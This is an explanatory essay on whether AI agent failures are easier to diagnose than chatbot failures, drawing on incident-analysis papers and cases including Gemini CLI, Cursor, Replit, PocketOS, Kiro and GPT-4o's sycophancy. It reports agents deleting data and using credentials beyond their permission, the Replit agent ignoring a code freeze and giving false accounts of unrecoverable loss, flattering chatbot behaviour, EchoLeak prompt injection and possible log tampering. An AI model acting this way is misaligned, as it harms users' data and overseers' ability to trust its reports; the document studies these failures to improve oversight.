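# Do action logs and visible damage make AI agent failures easier to diagnose than chatbot failures?

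## What an agent and a chatbot each leave behind when they fail

An AI agent carries out tasks by issuing commands or calling software tools, as well as writing text. A chatbot only writes text, and a person decides what to do with it. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing. In an agent, software called scaffolding turns some of the model's output into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command.

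An agent that fails usually leaves a list of the commands it ran and a change in the world, while a chatbot leaves a conversation. For example, coding agents have deleted company databases, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agent failures therefore look easier to explain and learn from, though this depends a good deal on what investigators want to know.

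### Two invented failures

Suppose a small firm lets an agent look after the disk space it rents from a cloud company. An employee tells the agent that last night's backup failed because the disk is full, and asks it to free some space. The agent runs three commands:

| Time | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | `df -h /srv` (how full is the disk?) | 98% full; exit code 0 |
| 14:02:19 | `du -sh /srv/*` (how large is each folder?) | `projects` 520 GB, `old_scans` 410 GB, `mail` 60 GB; exit code 0 |
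| 14:02:41 | `rm -rf /srv/old_scans` (delete this folder) | no output; exit code 0 |

An exit code is a number a program returns when it stops, and zero means no error. The agent then tells the employee that it has removed 410 GB of temporary files and that tonight's backup should run. In fact, the folder it deleted held the only copies of the firm's signed contracts.

Each row shows a tool call, which is one instruction from an agent to a piece of software, and the result that comes back. Together, in time order, the rows make up the action log. A transcript is the full record of one run, so it also includes the employee's request, the closing message and, if someone kept it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Nobody kept the chain of thought here. The loss of the folder is a side effect, which is any change an agent makes outside its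 own conversation, intended or not. The cloud company probably has its own entry for the deletion, which is called an outside record because it comes from the system the agent acted on and not from the agent's operator.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, send email and control a browser. They installed it on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action, and compared successive images to see which files had changed. OpenClaw logs every tool call with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. It logs the result with the same identifier, a timestamp and an error flag. Results from shell commands may also include an exit code and a duration.

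Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what would help his sore back. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen three times a day with food, which is bad advice because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The record contains his question and the answer, probably with the time and the name of the model. It doesn't show whether he took the ibuprofen or asked a pharmacist first, or, if he had a bleed the following week, whether the ibuprofen caused it. But the error is in the reply itself, so it is easier to find than an agent's error, which can require searching a long run of commands.

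Gruber and Hilgert found a similar contrast when they compared their own inventory with an earlier forensic study of ChatGPT's mobile app. The phone held messages, uploaded files, voice recordings and account settings, but no reasoning and almost no record of actions, though the provider's servers may hold more. But an agent leaves an action log only if someone has built it to do so. The comparison also included AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, and investigators had recovered no structured record of tool calls there either, partly because they had not treated such records as evidence to look for, and partly because AutoGen had deprecated its runtime logging.

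### What the log can answer

When an agent or a chatbot fails, an investigator wants to know what the system did, whose system it was, what harm followed, and why the system did it.

The action log is direct evidence of what the system did. It records the command, the folder and the time to the second. It also casts doubt on the closing message, since nothing in the three calls established that the files were temporary. But a log can be too fine-grained to help. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report attacks on AI agents, gives the example of an agent that works through a web browser. Its log may record a click on a certain region of the page, when the investigator needs to know that the agent clicked the "approve" button.

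The log only partly shows whose system acted. The firm has the agent's own record and can see at once that its agent ran the command. The cloud company sees only a deletion under some account, which may belong to an employee, an agent using that employee's permissions, or an agent with its own identity. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to include the identity behind each tool call and the person or other agent that delegated the task. This problem rarely comes up with the chatbot, because the man knows which app he opened.

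The log is also only partial evidence of harm. An exit code of zero is good evidence that the folder is gone, but someone who knows the firm has to say whether it mattered. Still, an investigator can identify a specific loss and when it happened, which nobody can do from the conversation about ibuprofen.

The hardest question is why the agent acted as it did. The three rows are equally consistent with a model that took "old" in the folder's name to mean disposable and with one following a standing instruction never to bother the staff with questions. Gruber and Hilgert's procedure first reconstructs what the agent did and when, and leaves the reasons to a later step, which they call interpretive. Several things weaken that later step. Model providers often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or an encrypted version of it. OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text the model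 was given when it acted. An investigator also cannot simply rerun the agent and watch, because its actions can vary between runs. Given the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks instead.

### The claim and the doubt

The claim to test is that agent failures are easier to trace than chatbot failures. An agent's actions are discrete and recorded with the time, investigators can check them against outside records, and the damage gives a definite place from which to work backwards. In the firm's case, an investigator can easily trace the missing folder to the last command that touched it, time-stamped 14:02:41.

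That command is the decisive step, the earliest action in a run that would have prevented the failure if the agent had done it correctly. The root cause is instead the condition (in training, instructions, permissions or surroundings) that must change to prevent the failure from recurring. Here it might be the permission to delete anything on the disk, or a request that didn't specify what could be deleted. If the firm restores the folder but changes neither, the same agent may delete something else later. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), for instance, uses "root cause" for the first divergence from a correct execution, which is close to the decisive step.

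Different sources support the use of logs and the link between an agent's actions and the damage. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed early on that both the company running an agent and the companies whose tools it uses should keep activity logs, so that investigators could trace harms to their source. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* holds that an agent's real-time actions directly cause incidents, whatever part design and context play in how the failures arise.

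OpenAI comes closest to advocating learning from failure. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues generally that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies this to a model that works unattended for long periods. During limited internal use, staff told the model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging tool. But the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model made one. OpenAI paused access after this and other failures, built new tests from them, added a monitor that reads the whole run, and restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions.

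That is decent evidence that a developer can learn from agent failures. But the account is the developer's own and gives no figures for the improvement, and neither OpenAI document compares agents with chatbots. Parts of the post also count against the claim. OpenAI warns that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence as a whole does not, in which case an investigator has no single bad command to find. It also concedes that the replays might not have reproduced the same misbehaviour.

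Logs may not make diagnosis easier, because they show what an agent did but not why, and they can grow faster than anyone can read them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that commercial monitoring tools capture every tool call, but the only record of the agent's reasoning is whatever the surrounding software happened to save. It proposes a structured note of the agent's intent, observations and inferences, made when the agent acts. Such notes would help, but they might have the same weakness as the reasoning summaries that providers release. Gruber and Hilgert point out that in those summaries, models frequently fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers.

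*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives a worked example in which tracing only partly locates the source of a failure. A user of GPT-Researcher, an agent application that looks things up and writes reports, submits an incident report. The analyst can use the traces to rule out fabrication by the model and manipulated web pages, which leaves a poisoned knowledge base as the remaining possible cause. But the administrator has to remove one particular file from among hundreds of documents, and the traces don't show which one. The paper uses the example to argue for better tracing tools, so the example may be unusually hard to trace. Even so, the traces narrow three possible causes to one, which would not be possible with the ibuprofen conversation.

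The invented log has three rows, but real ones can reach millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with the relevant evidence sparse and far from the final outcome, according to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds that failures are hard to locate because runs are partly random, often involve several agents and depend on noisy tool output. An analysis agent, an AI system that reads and summarises the records of other AI systems, can do this reading, but *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* reports that language models tend to settle on a plausible-looking failure before they have gone through the evidence. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best models of the time were unreliable at diagnosis, though models have improved a great deal since.

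Reading the log afterwards may also be too late to limit the damage. Chan and colleagues worried in 2024 that agents could take several consequential actions before a human noticed, as the agent in the invented example did in thirty seconds.

### Sorting the causes

If the hard part is explaining why a failure happened, investigators need a way to classify possible causes and work out what evidence would tell them apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers one, modelled on the methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use for human error. It sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

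System factors are training and design choices that stay the same wherever someone uses the agent: the training data and feedback, the learning method, the scaffolding, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions, or instructions hidden in a web page (a prompt injection). Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most direct cause of the damage.

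The deletion of the contracts could go under any of these headings. Perhaps the scaffolding had no rule requiring the agent to ask before deleting. The request was certainly vague. The log contains no call to open the folder, which suggests a failure of observation. Different people would have to act on each of these causes. The developer could add an approval step, and the firm could restrict the agent's permissions.

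Ezell and colleagues then list the information that would help to test each kind of explanation. In condensed form:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt; scaffolding logs | helps | – | – |
| User's request; outside material the agent read | – | helps | – |
| Reasoning traces; responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | helps | helps | helps |
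| System documentation, change logs and artifacts | helps | – | – |
| Tool version, permissions, state and errors | – | helps | – |
| Exact configuration and access to the model, mainly for re-running the incident | helps | helps | helps |

The first three rows are all parts of what the framework calls an activity log, which is broader than an action log because it includes every input and output of the model and the scaffolding. The table gives the claim some support, since the record of actions helps in every column, but that help is limited. The framework defines a cognitive error as an observable flaw in output or behaviour, and expressly does not assume a human-like mind behind it. Calling the deletion a failure of observation therefore describes the act more exactly but does not identify the condition that produced it. To find that condition, the investigator has to examine the system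 and its context, where the documents often belong to someone else.

The paper's own case, EchoLeak, has this problem. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could say only that the assistant may have failed to tell the planted commands from the user's requests, or may have told them apart and obeyed anyway. To determine which, they would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the change history, none of which were public. Even full access would not always reveal the cause. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company had every internal record and still wrote only that its changes "may have played a part".

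### What changes when the failure is an agent's

Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents with other AI systems most directly. Their paper draws on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry, so it reports considered opinion rather than measurement, and it deals more with attacks on agents than with agents' own mistakes. An incident with an ordinary AI system may involve a single input and output, while an agent incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and exchanges with its surroundings. Agents can also affect the operating system and connected services directly, so the possible damage is wider, and one agent may contain several models. They add that these features are not strictly unique to agents but are much more pronounced in them.

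Some of this helps the investigator, because a longer sequence has more points to check, but some of it makes the work harder. An attacker can plant false material in an agent's memory long before it causes harm, so Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of every read and write to memory, which the 2025 framework did not include. EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and they note that a slowly planted attack may take longer than that. They also want to know how much freedom the agent actually had at each point, rather than how much its designers intended, because a person who clicked "approve" is part of the explanation. When several models work together, every component may behave as its makers expected and the harm may come from how they combine. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) adds that attribution gets difficult when logs record only the surface exchanges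 between agents and not which information flowed where.

An agent may also be able to alter the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could manipulate logs to hide what it has done, a risk that hardly applies to a chatbot that can only write replies. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in a folder on the same machine where it runs commands. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcripts with a second set of runtime logs and treating a call that appears only in the runtime logs as a possible sign of tampering. But OpenClaw's clean-up routine deletes those logs once they are more than 24 hours old. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a blog post about the July 2026 break-in, Haldar concludes that the record should be stored where the agent can't write to it, and that the software keeping it should only add entries. If the firm's agent had stored its action log in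 `old_scans`, the third command would have deleted the log along with the contracts, and only the cloud company's entry would be left.

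## Coding agents that deleted files and databases

In four widely reported cases from July 2025 to April 2026, a coding agent seemed to have deleted something by mistake. This ought to be the easiest kind of AI failure to explain, because a single agent runs a handful of commands and the user knows what is missing. In three of the cases, people broadly agreed on what the agent had done and argued about whose fault it was. In the other, which involved Google's Gemini CLI, the user had a log of the commands but still reached the wrong conclusion about what had happened to his files.

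### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that runs in the command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was comparing it with Anthropic's Claude Code, asked it to rename its working folder and move the files in it to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". He described the result in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Programmers discussed his write-up at length on the forum Hacker News, and a copy of the discussion on frontpage includes many quotations from it and readers' attempts to check it.

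| Step | What the agent did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considered renaming the folder it was working in | It wrote that it couldn't, and that it would try a different approach |
| 2 | `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` (make a new folder beside this one) | No error message |
| 3 | `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` (move the files there) | The loose files left the folder, but the subfolders stayed |
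| 4 | Moved the subfolders separately | The original folder was empty |
| 5 | Tried to undo the moves, at Gupta's request | It couldn't find the new folder |

The two dots stand for the folder one level up, which should have been Gupta's desktop. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder but not the subfolders, so the agent had to handle those afterwards.

The agent then told Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". It wrote that the `mkdir` command had probably failed without showing an error, that it had wrongly assumed the later moves had succeeded, and that his data was lost.

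Gupta's reconstruction starts from the same failed command. He argued that if the new folder didn't exist, Windows would treat each move as a renaming. The first file would be renamed "anuraag_xyz project", the second would take the same name and replace it, and so on until only the last file was left. The agent could have prevented this by listing the desktop's contents after step 2 to see whether the new folder was there. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeated this account and treated the missing check as the core technical failure.

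Windows doesn't seem to rename files in the way Gupta's explanation requires. He cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming behaviour, but readers who followed his link couldn't find it there. One of them pointed out that if someone tries to move several files to a name that isn't a folder, the `move` command stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". According to Microsoft, the command also asks before it overwrites anything, unless it is running in a batch script (a file of saved commands). Gupta may have been using PowerShell, a newer Windows command line with its own version of the command. Microsoft explains that in PowerShell the first file takes the missing folder's name, and the command then reports an error because a file of that name already exists. In both versions, at most one file changes its name and the rest stay where they are. Another reader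 noticed that on Gupta's theory the last file should still have been on the desktop under its new name, but the session's output showed no such file.

One reader guessed that `mkdir` had worked, but in an unexpected place. If the agent's software reached the project through a shortcut stored elsewhere on the disk, the asterisk would pick out the right files while the two dots led to the wrong parent folder. Something like this probably did happen, because the last comment in the thread quotes a later GitHub message in which Gupta said he had found the files in the root of his C: drive "upon a deeper search". He still thought there was a bug, though a much less severe one, and said that the agent's replies and a later analysis by Gemini and Claude had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole". He had warned readers in his write-up that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and that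 AI had helped him with that part.

This complicates the claim that logs make agent failures easy to trace, because Gupta was wrong about what the agent had done, which is what a log should show most clearly. The log contained the agent's commands, but apparently not the full address of the folder that the two dots stood for. A listing of that folder would have settled the matter in seconds, but the agent wrote that its security constraints stopped it from searching outside the project folder. If that is true, Gemini CLI could send files out of the folder but couldn't then look for them, which seems more useful to fix than one unchecked command. Another reader partly blamed Gupta, because his request took the agent outside the folder its makers meant it to stay in.

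But the commands were exact enough for strangers to try similar ones on their own computers and find the flaw in his account.

The correction hasn't spread as widely as the original story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the files as permanently deleted and all but one as overwritten, although its editor's note links to the GitHub discussion in which Gupta reported finding them. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, refers to "irreversible data loss". People who rely on such entries will read about a loss that probably never happened.

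Gupta's first lesson from the episode was that he should pay for Claude, because he wanted an AI "that doesn't accidentally delete my files". Readers on frontpage replied with stories of Claude accidentally deleting files too. One had asked it to remove a function from a file, and it deleted the whole file.

### A log that did settle the cause

*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a bug report by a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is a better example of how logs help diagnosis. The agent had moved a project folder from the desktop to another drive and was trying to remove the empty original. It used `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The command contained nested quotation marks, and the path was garbled somewhere between the agent and Windows, leaving an instruction to delete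 `C:\`, the whole drive.

The user worked this out partly from the output. Removing one empty folder would have finished at once, but this command had produced a long list. The log also showed that, one step earlier, the user had accepted the agent's use of a tool for deleting a single file. It had no such entry for the three shell commands around the deletion of the drive. So Cursor had asked for permission to delete one file and then, without asking, run a command that erased a drive.

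This is one user's analysis, but it includes instructions for reproducing the fault on a virtual machine, so others can check it. Cursor also seems to accept the general diagnosis. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, someone who appears to be on its staff replied that the editor's protections against deletion "don't cover every quoting variant yet".

The user could locate a missing safeguard from the approval entries alone, without knowing why the model wrote the command with those quotation marks, whereas Gupta had nothing comparable.

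### Replit

Replit sells a service that builds and hosts software from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, had been trying it in what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment. On 18 July 2025 he posted on X that Replit had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Two days later Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, the one a live product depends on, and called this "unacceptable". SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reproduces both posts.

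That answered two of the four questions almost immediately. Lemkin knew what the agent had deleted, and Masad accepted that the agent was Replit's.

The harm was harder to establish, because Lemkin at first relied on the agent's account. The agent said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible because it had destroyed all the versions. Analytics India Magazine reported this as fact and added that "the AI's own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion". Those "logs" may well have been the agent's messages to Lemkin rather than a record of its commands. Later on 18 July, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but says he did it manually.

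Even a perfect action log might not have corrected the agent's claim that the data was gone for good. The log would have shown the command that deleted the data, but recovery depended on what copies Replit held elsewhere. Masad said the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project, The Stack reports. Lemkin found out that the agent was wrong by trying the rollback. According to SaaStr, the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding the database from scratch, the loss could have become permanent.

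Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV. If he was right, an investigator would have had to be careful with anything in the project that the agent had written, including its test results.

SaaStr's explanations for the incident vary widely in quality. One is that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. The others are easier to check. The preview and development versions of the app shared a database, which nobody at SaaStr had expected. The team had also warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still make changes.

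The fixes that Masad announced, which Fortune and Analytics India Magazine list, match these problems quite well:

| Problem | Announced change |
|---|---|
| An agent in development could reach production data | Automatic separation of the two databases, with staging environments (copies for testing) to follow |
| Replit couldn't enforce a code freeze | A mode in which the agent can plan and chat but not change code |
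| The agent was wrong about the rollback | Better rollback, and compulsory access to Replit's internal documentation for agents |

Masad's team began introducing the first of these fixes over the weekend, while he was still promising a postmortem to determine what had happened. This is good evidence that a company can learn quickly from an agent's failure, but Replit needed very little diagnosis to do so. Software companies have long kept development and production separate, and Replit could adopt the practice without finding out why its agent ignored eleven warnings. The fixes therefore protect the database, but the agent might still ignore another warning.

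### Asking the agent what happened

Gemini CLI and the Replit agent both wrote detailed accounts of their own failures. Both accounts were wrong about the most important fact, which was that the data still existed. The press liked these accounts because they read like confessions. Tom's Hardware reports that the Replit agent rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The claim that it had panicked then appeared in SFist's headline and in SaaStr's own explanation.

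A dramatic apology is poor evidence of a serious failure, because some models write them in routine sessions. One commenter on frontpage had seen Gemini output that it was "beyond embarrassed" after some failed guesses at a bug. Another had seen it give up on a debugging task with the explanation that its contributions had "only made things worse". If Gemini wrote to Gupta in the same style, the tone of its message reflected the model's habits, and he could not use it to judge what had happened to his files.

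The same commenters disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it did something. One argued that a model can't examine its own workings, so it can only write what a person might say in its position. Another replied that it can at least read the record of the session, usually much faster than the user can, and that some products don't show the user the full record. A third suggested a test in which the user invents a record of things the model never did, then asks the model why it did them. In this commenter's experience, the model gives a reason, such as that it was checking whether the user was paying attention.

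That last point is an anecdote, but it illustrates the difficulty. If a model will explain actions it never took, its explanation of an action it did take is weak evidence of the cause, however plausible it sounds. The agent can still be useful for reading its own log. When a user of Antigravity, another of Google's coding agents, found an entire D: drive empty, the agent looked at the logs and replied that a command meant to clear a project's cache "appears to have incorrectly targeted" the root of the drive, 3DTested reports. Anyone with the log can check that statement, but nobody can check in the same way whether the Replit agent panicked.

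Agents can misread logs too. Gemini CLI said it had reviewed its commands, then told Gupta that the folder had never existed. Investigators can reasonably use an agent's account as a list of places to look, provided they check each one.

### PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026, probably on Friday 24 April, though accounts differ on the date. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the failure in a post on X. Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token (a sort of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. This required one API call and took nine seconds. The deletion also erased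 the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

Nobody seriously disputed this sequence. People knew which request had deleted the data, which agent had sent it and which token had authorised it. Comparable facts had been enough to end the investigation in the Gemini CLI case, but here people had barely begun to argue about the cause.

Many headlines blamed the model. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its instructions. The guess fits the record, since the agent was working in staging and had no evident reason to delete production data. But the explanation has the same weakness as the other confessions, because the model wrote it afterward from the same record that everyone else could read.

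Crane focused more on the companies around the model. He complained that Cursor's advertised safeguards against destructive actions had not stopped this one. He blamed Railway for accepting the request without confirmation and for keeping the backups with the data. He also objected to the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains but which allowed almost any action in the company's account, including deleting a volume.

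Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, gave a different account. He said a customer had given an AI a token with full permissions, and the AI had called an old part of Railway's API that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Other critics were harder on PocketOS, asking why the token was in a file the agent could read and why the company's most recent separate backup was about three months old.

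All of these people could be right, because the failure had more than one root cause. At least four safeguards were missing, and any one of them would have saved the data: a token limited to domains, a delay before deletion, an approval step the agent couldn't skip, or a recent backup kept elsewhere. The log shows that the request passed through all four gaps, but it can't show which company should have closed one first, because that depends on what each had promised and what a customer could reasonably be expected to know.

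PocketOS could move its backups and tidy up its tokens, but only Railway could change the API and only Anthropic could retrain the model. This gives everyone a reason to prefer a cause that somebody else has to fix. Railway still recovered the data within days and changed the old part of the API so that deletions there are also delayed. This was the third case in which the first account described a permanent loss and the data later came back. People lost working time in all three cases, and in PocketOS's case had to run a business without their records, but the deletion logs were a poor guide to how serious the damage would turn out to be.

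### Kiro and the AWS outage

Amazon and the press disagreed about whether an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was an AI failure. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

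Amazon replied publicly that user error caused the outage. It said an engineer had wider permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing the commands. It also said the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in a single region.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The newspaper described what the agent chose to do, and Amazon described the permissions that allowed the choice to take effect. In the incident-analysis framework of Ezell and colleagues, the permissions would be a contextual factor and the choice a cognitive error. An incident can easily have both, but the label "user error" covers only the permissions.

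Amazon's comparison with a human engineer is the weaker part of its reply. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but might not have been as likely to. To judge that, outsiders would need to see what the engineer asked Kiro to do, what Kiro proposed, and whether anyone approved it. Amazon has those records, but it also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in the answer. The newspaper's sources may have had their own reasons for talking, and their account can't replace the records. Amazon's main remedy was to require a second person to review access to production systems. This is sensible whichever account is right, since it guards against mistakes by engineers or agents.

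### Did Replit's lesson reach other companies?

Replit's experience suggested that companies should protect their data with technical barriers where they can, rather than rely on written instructions. A few days later, Gupta mentioned Replit's failure when he described his own experiment, yet he had run that experiment without a virtual machine or a backup, which surprised several readers. WinBuzzer presented the two failures as part of a pattern.

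Other products kept deleting data in the months before the PocketOS incident. Antigravity emptied the D: drive. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, users of the company's Codex agent described deletions outside the folders they had asked it to work on. One had told it to move a cache from one drive to another and lost about 700 GB. Another had asked it to move a project and lost the neighbouring files. The command this user posted has nested quotation marks around a path with spaces, much like the command that erased the C: drive in the Cursor case. Another commenter was surprised that there was no way to make the agent use the recycling bin.

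Posts like these can't show how often agents delete the wrong thing, because people whose files are fine have no reason to post. They do show that several large companies were still shipping agents that could permanently delete files on a user's computer, with no reliable safeguard to prevent it. The reasoning behind Replit's main fix also applies to personal computers, although the fix itself doesn't apply directly because they have no separate production database.

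In *agent deletes user's .git*, kingarrrt reported that Gemini CLI had deleted the folder containing a project's version history while trying to repair it. The user lost nothing because the file system took regular snapshots independently of the agent. A reader of Gupta's write-up had argued for the same approach. This reader wrote that confining an agent to its project folder wouldn't help if it deleted the project, so users needed a dependable way to reverse any sequence of changes.

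The companies in the PocketOS case also had safeguards in place. Railway already delayed deletions in most of its product, and Cursor advertised safeguards of its own. PocketOS had separated its staging environment from production, which was the first change Replit made after July 2025, but the token the agent found worked in both.

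## Chatbot failures with no damaging action to trace

Chatbot failures seldom leave visible damage, such as a missing folder or database, that investigators can trace backwards. The fault may be a change of tone across millions of replies, or the harm may depend on what somebody did after reading them. Developers can still check the change history, which lists what they altered in a product and when. It can partly substitute for an action log, and in a few chatbot failures it has led to a cause.

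### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions run before release. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy,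 and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good evaluation and A/B results, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test may have misled OpenAI. If the fault was that the model pleased people too much, users who liked the new version were partly responding to that fault, and OpenAI was counting their approval as a reason to release it. Users would not respond with approval if an agent deleted their database.

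OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst of it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully undone quickly, roughly five days after the rollout began, and OpenAI could do this without knowing which part of the update was to blame.

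The way OpenAI builds these updates made the responsible part harder to find. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

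Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. If the fault appeared only when changes were combined, repeating those tests would not find it, and the company would have to train and compare versions with different sets of changes. Three changes give eight possible versions, and ten give 1,024. OpenAI would also have to measure sycophancy in every version, and it was only then adding such a test to its release process.

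OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was much shorter, and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, criticised it as thin. He compared the fuller account to "a good outage postmortem", which seems fair as a description of its candour. But a good postmortem usually identifies a fault that engineers can reproduce, whereas OpenAI identified several changes that might have contributed to the sycophancy.

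The harm the update did is even less clear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health, but didn't estimate how many people had acted on bad advice. As with the man on warfarin, the conversations alone would seldom show what people did next.

### Claude's degraded answers

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude.

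| Fault | Reach | Introduced | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 5 August | 4 September |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

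The routing bug lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, while the stray characters lasted eight. This was partly because the routing bug affected few people until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made it much worse. But a Thai word in the middle of an English answer is also an obvious fault that a user can report exactly. A somewhat worse answer is much harder to report, because language models choose their words partly at random and sometimes give poor answers even when everything is working.

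More people noticed the problem than the percentages suggest. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people had persistent problems while others had none, and their reports conflicted.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often reaches a good answer despite an isolated mistake. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It had a change history, but several changes overlapped and the complaints didn't clearly match any of them.

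Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. Most users would probably want these limits. Agent developers may face similar limits, because an agent's transcript can contain a company's code or somebody's email.

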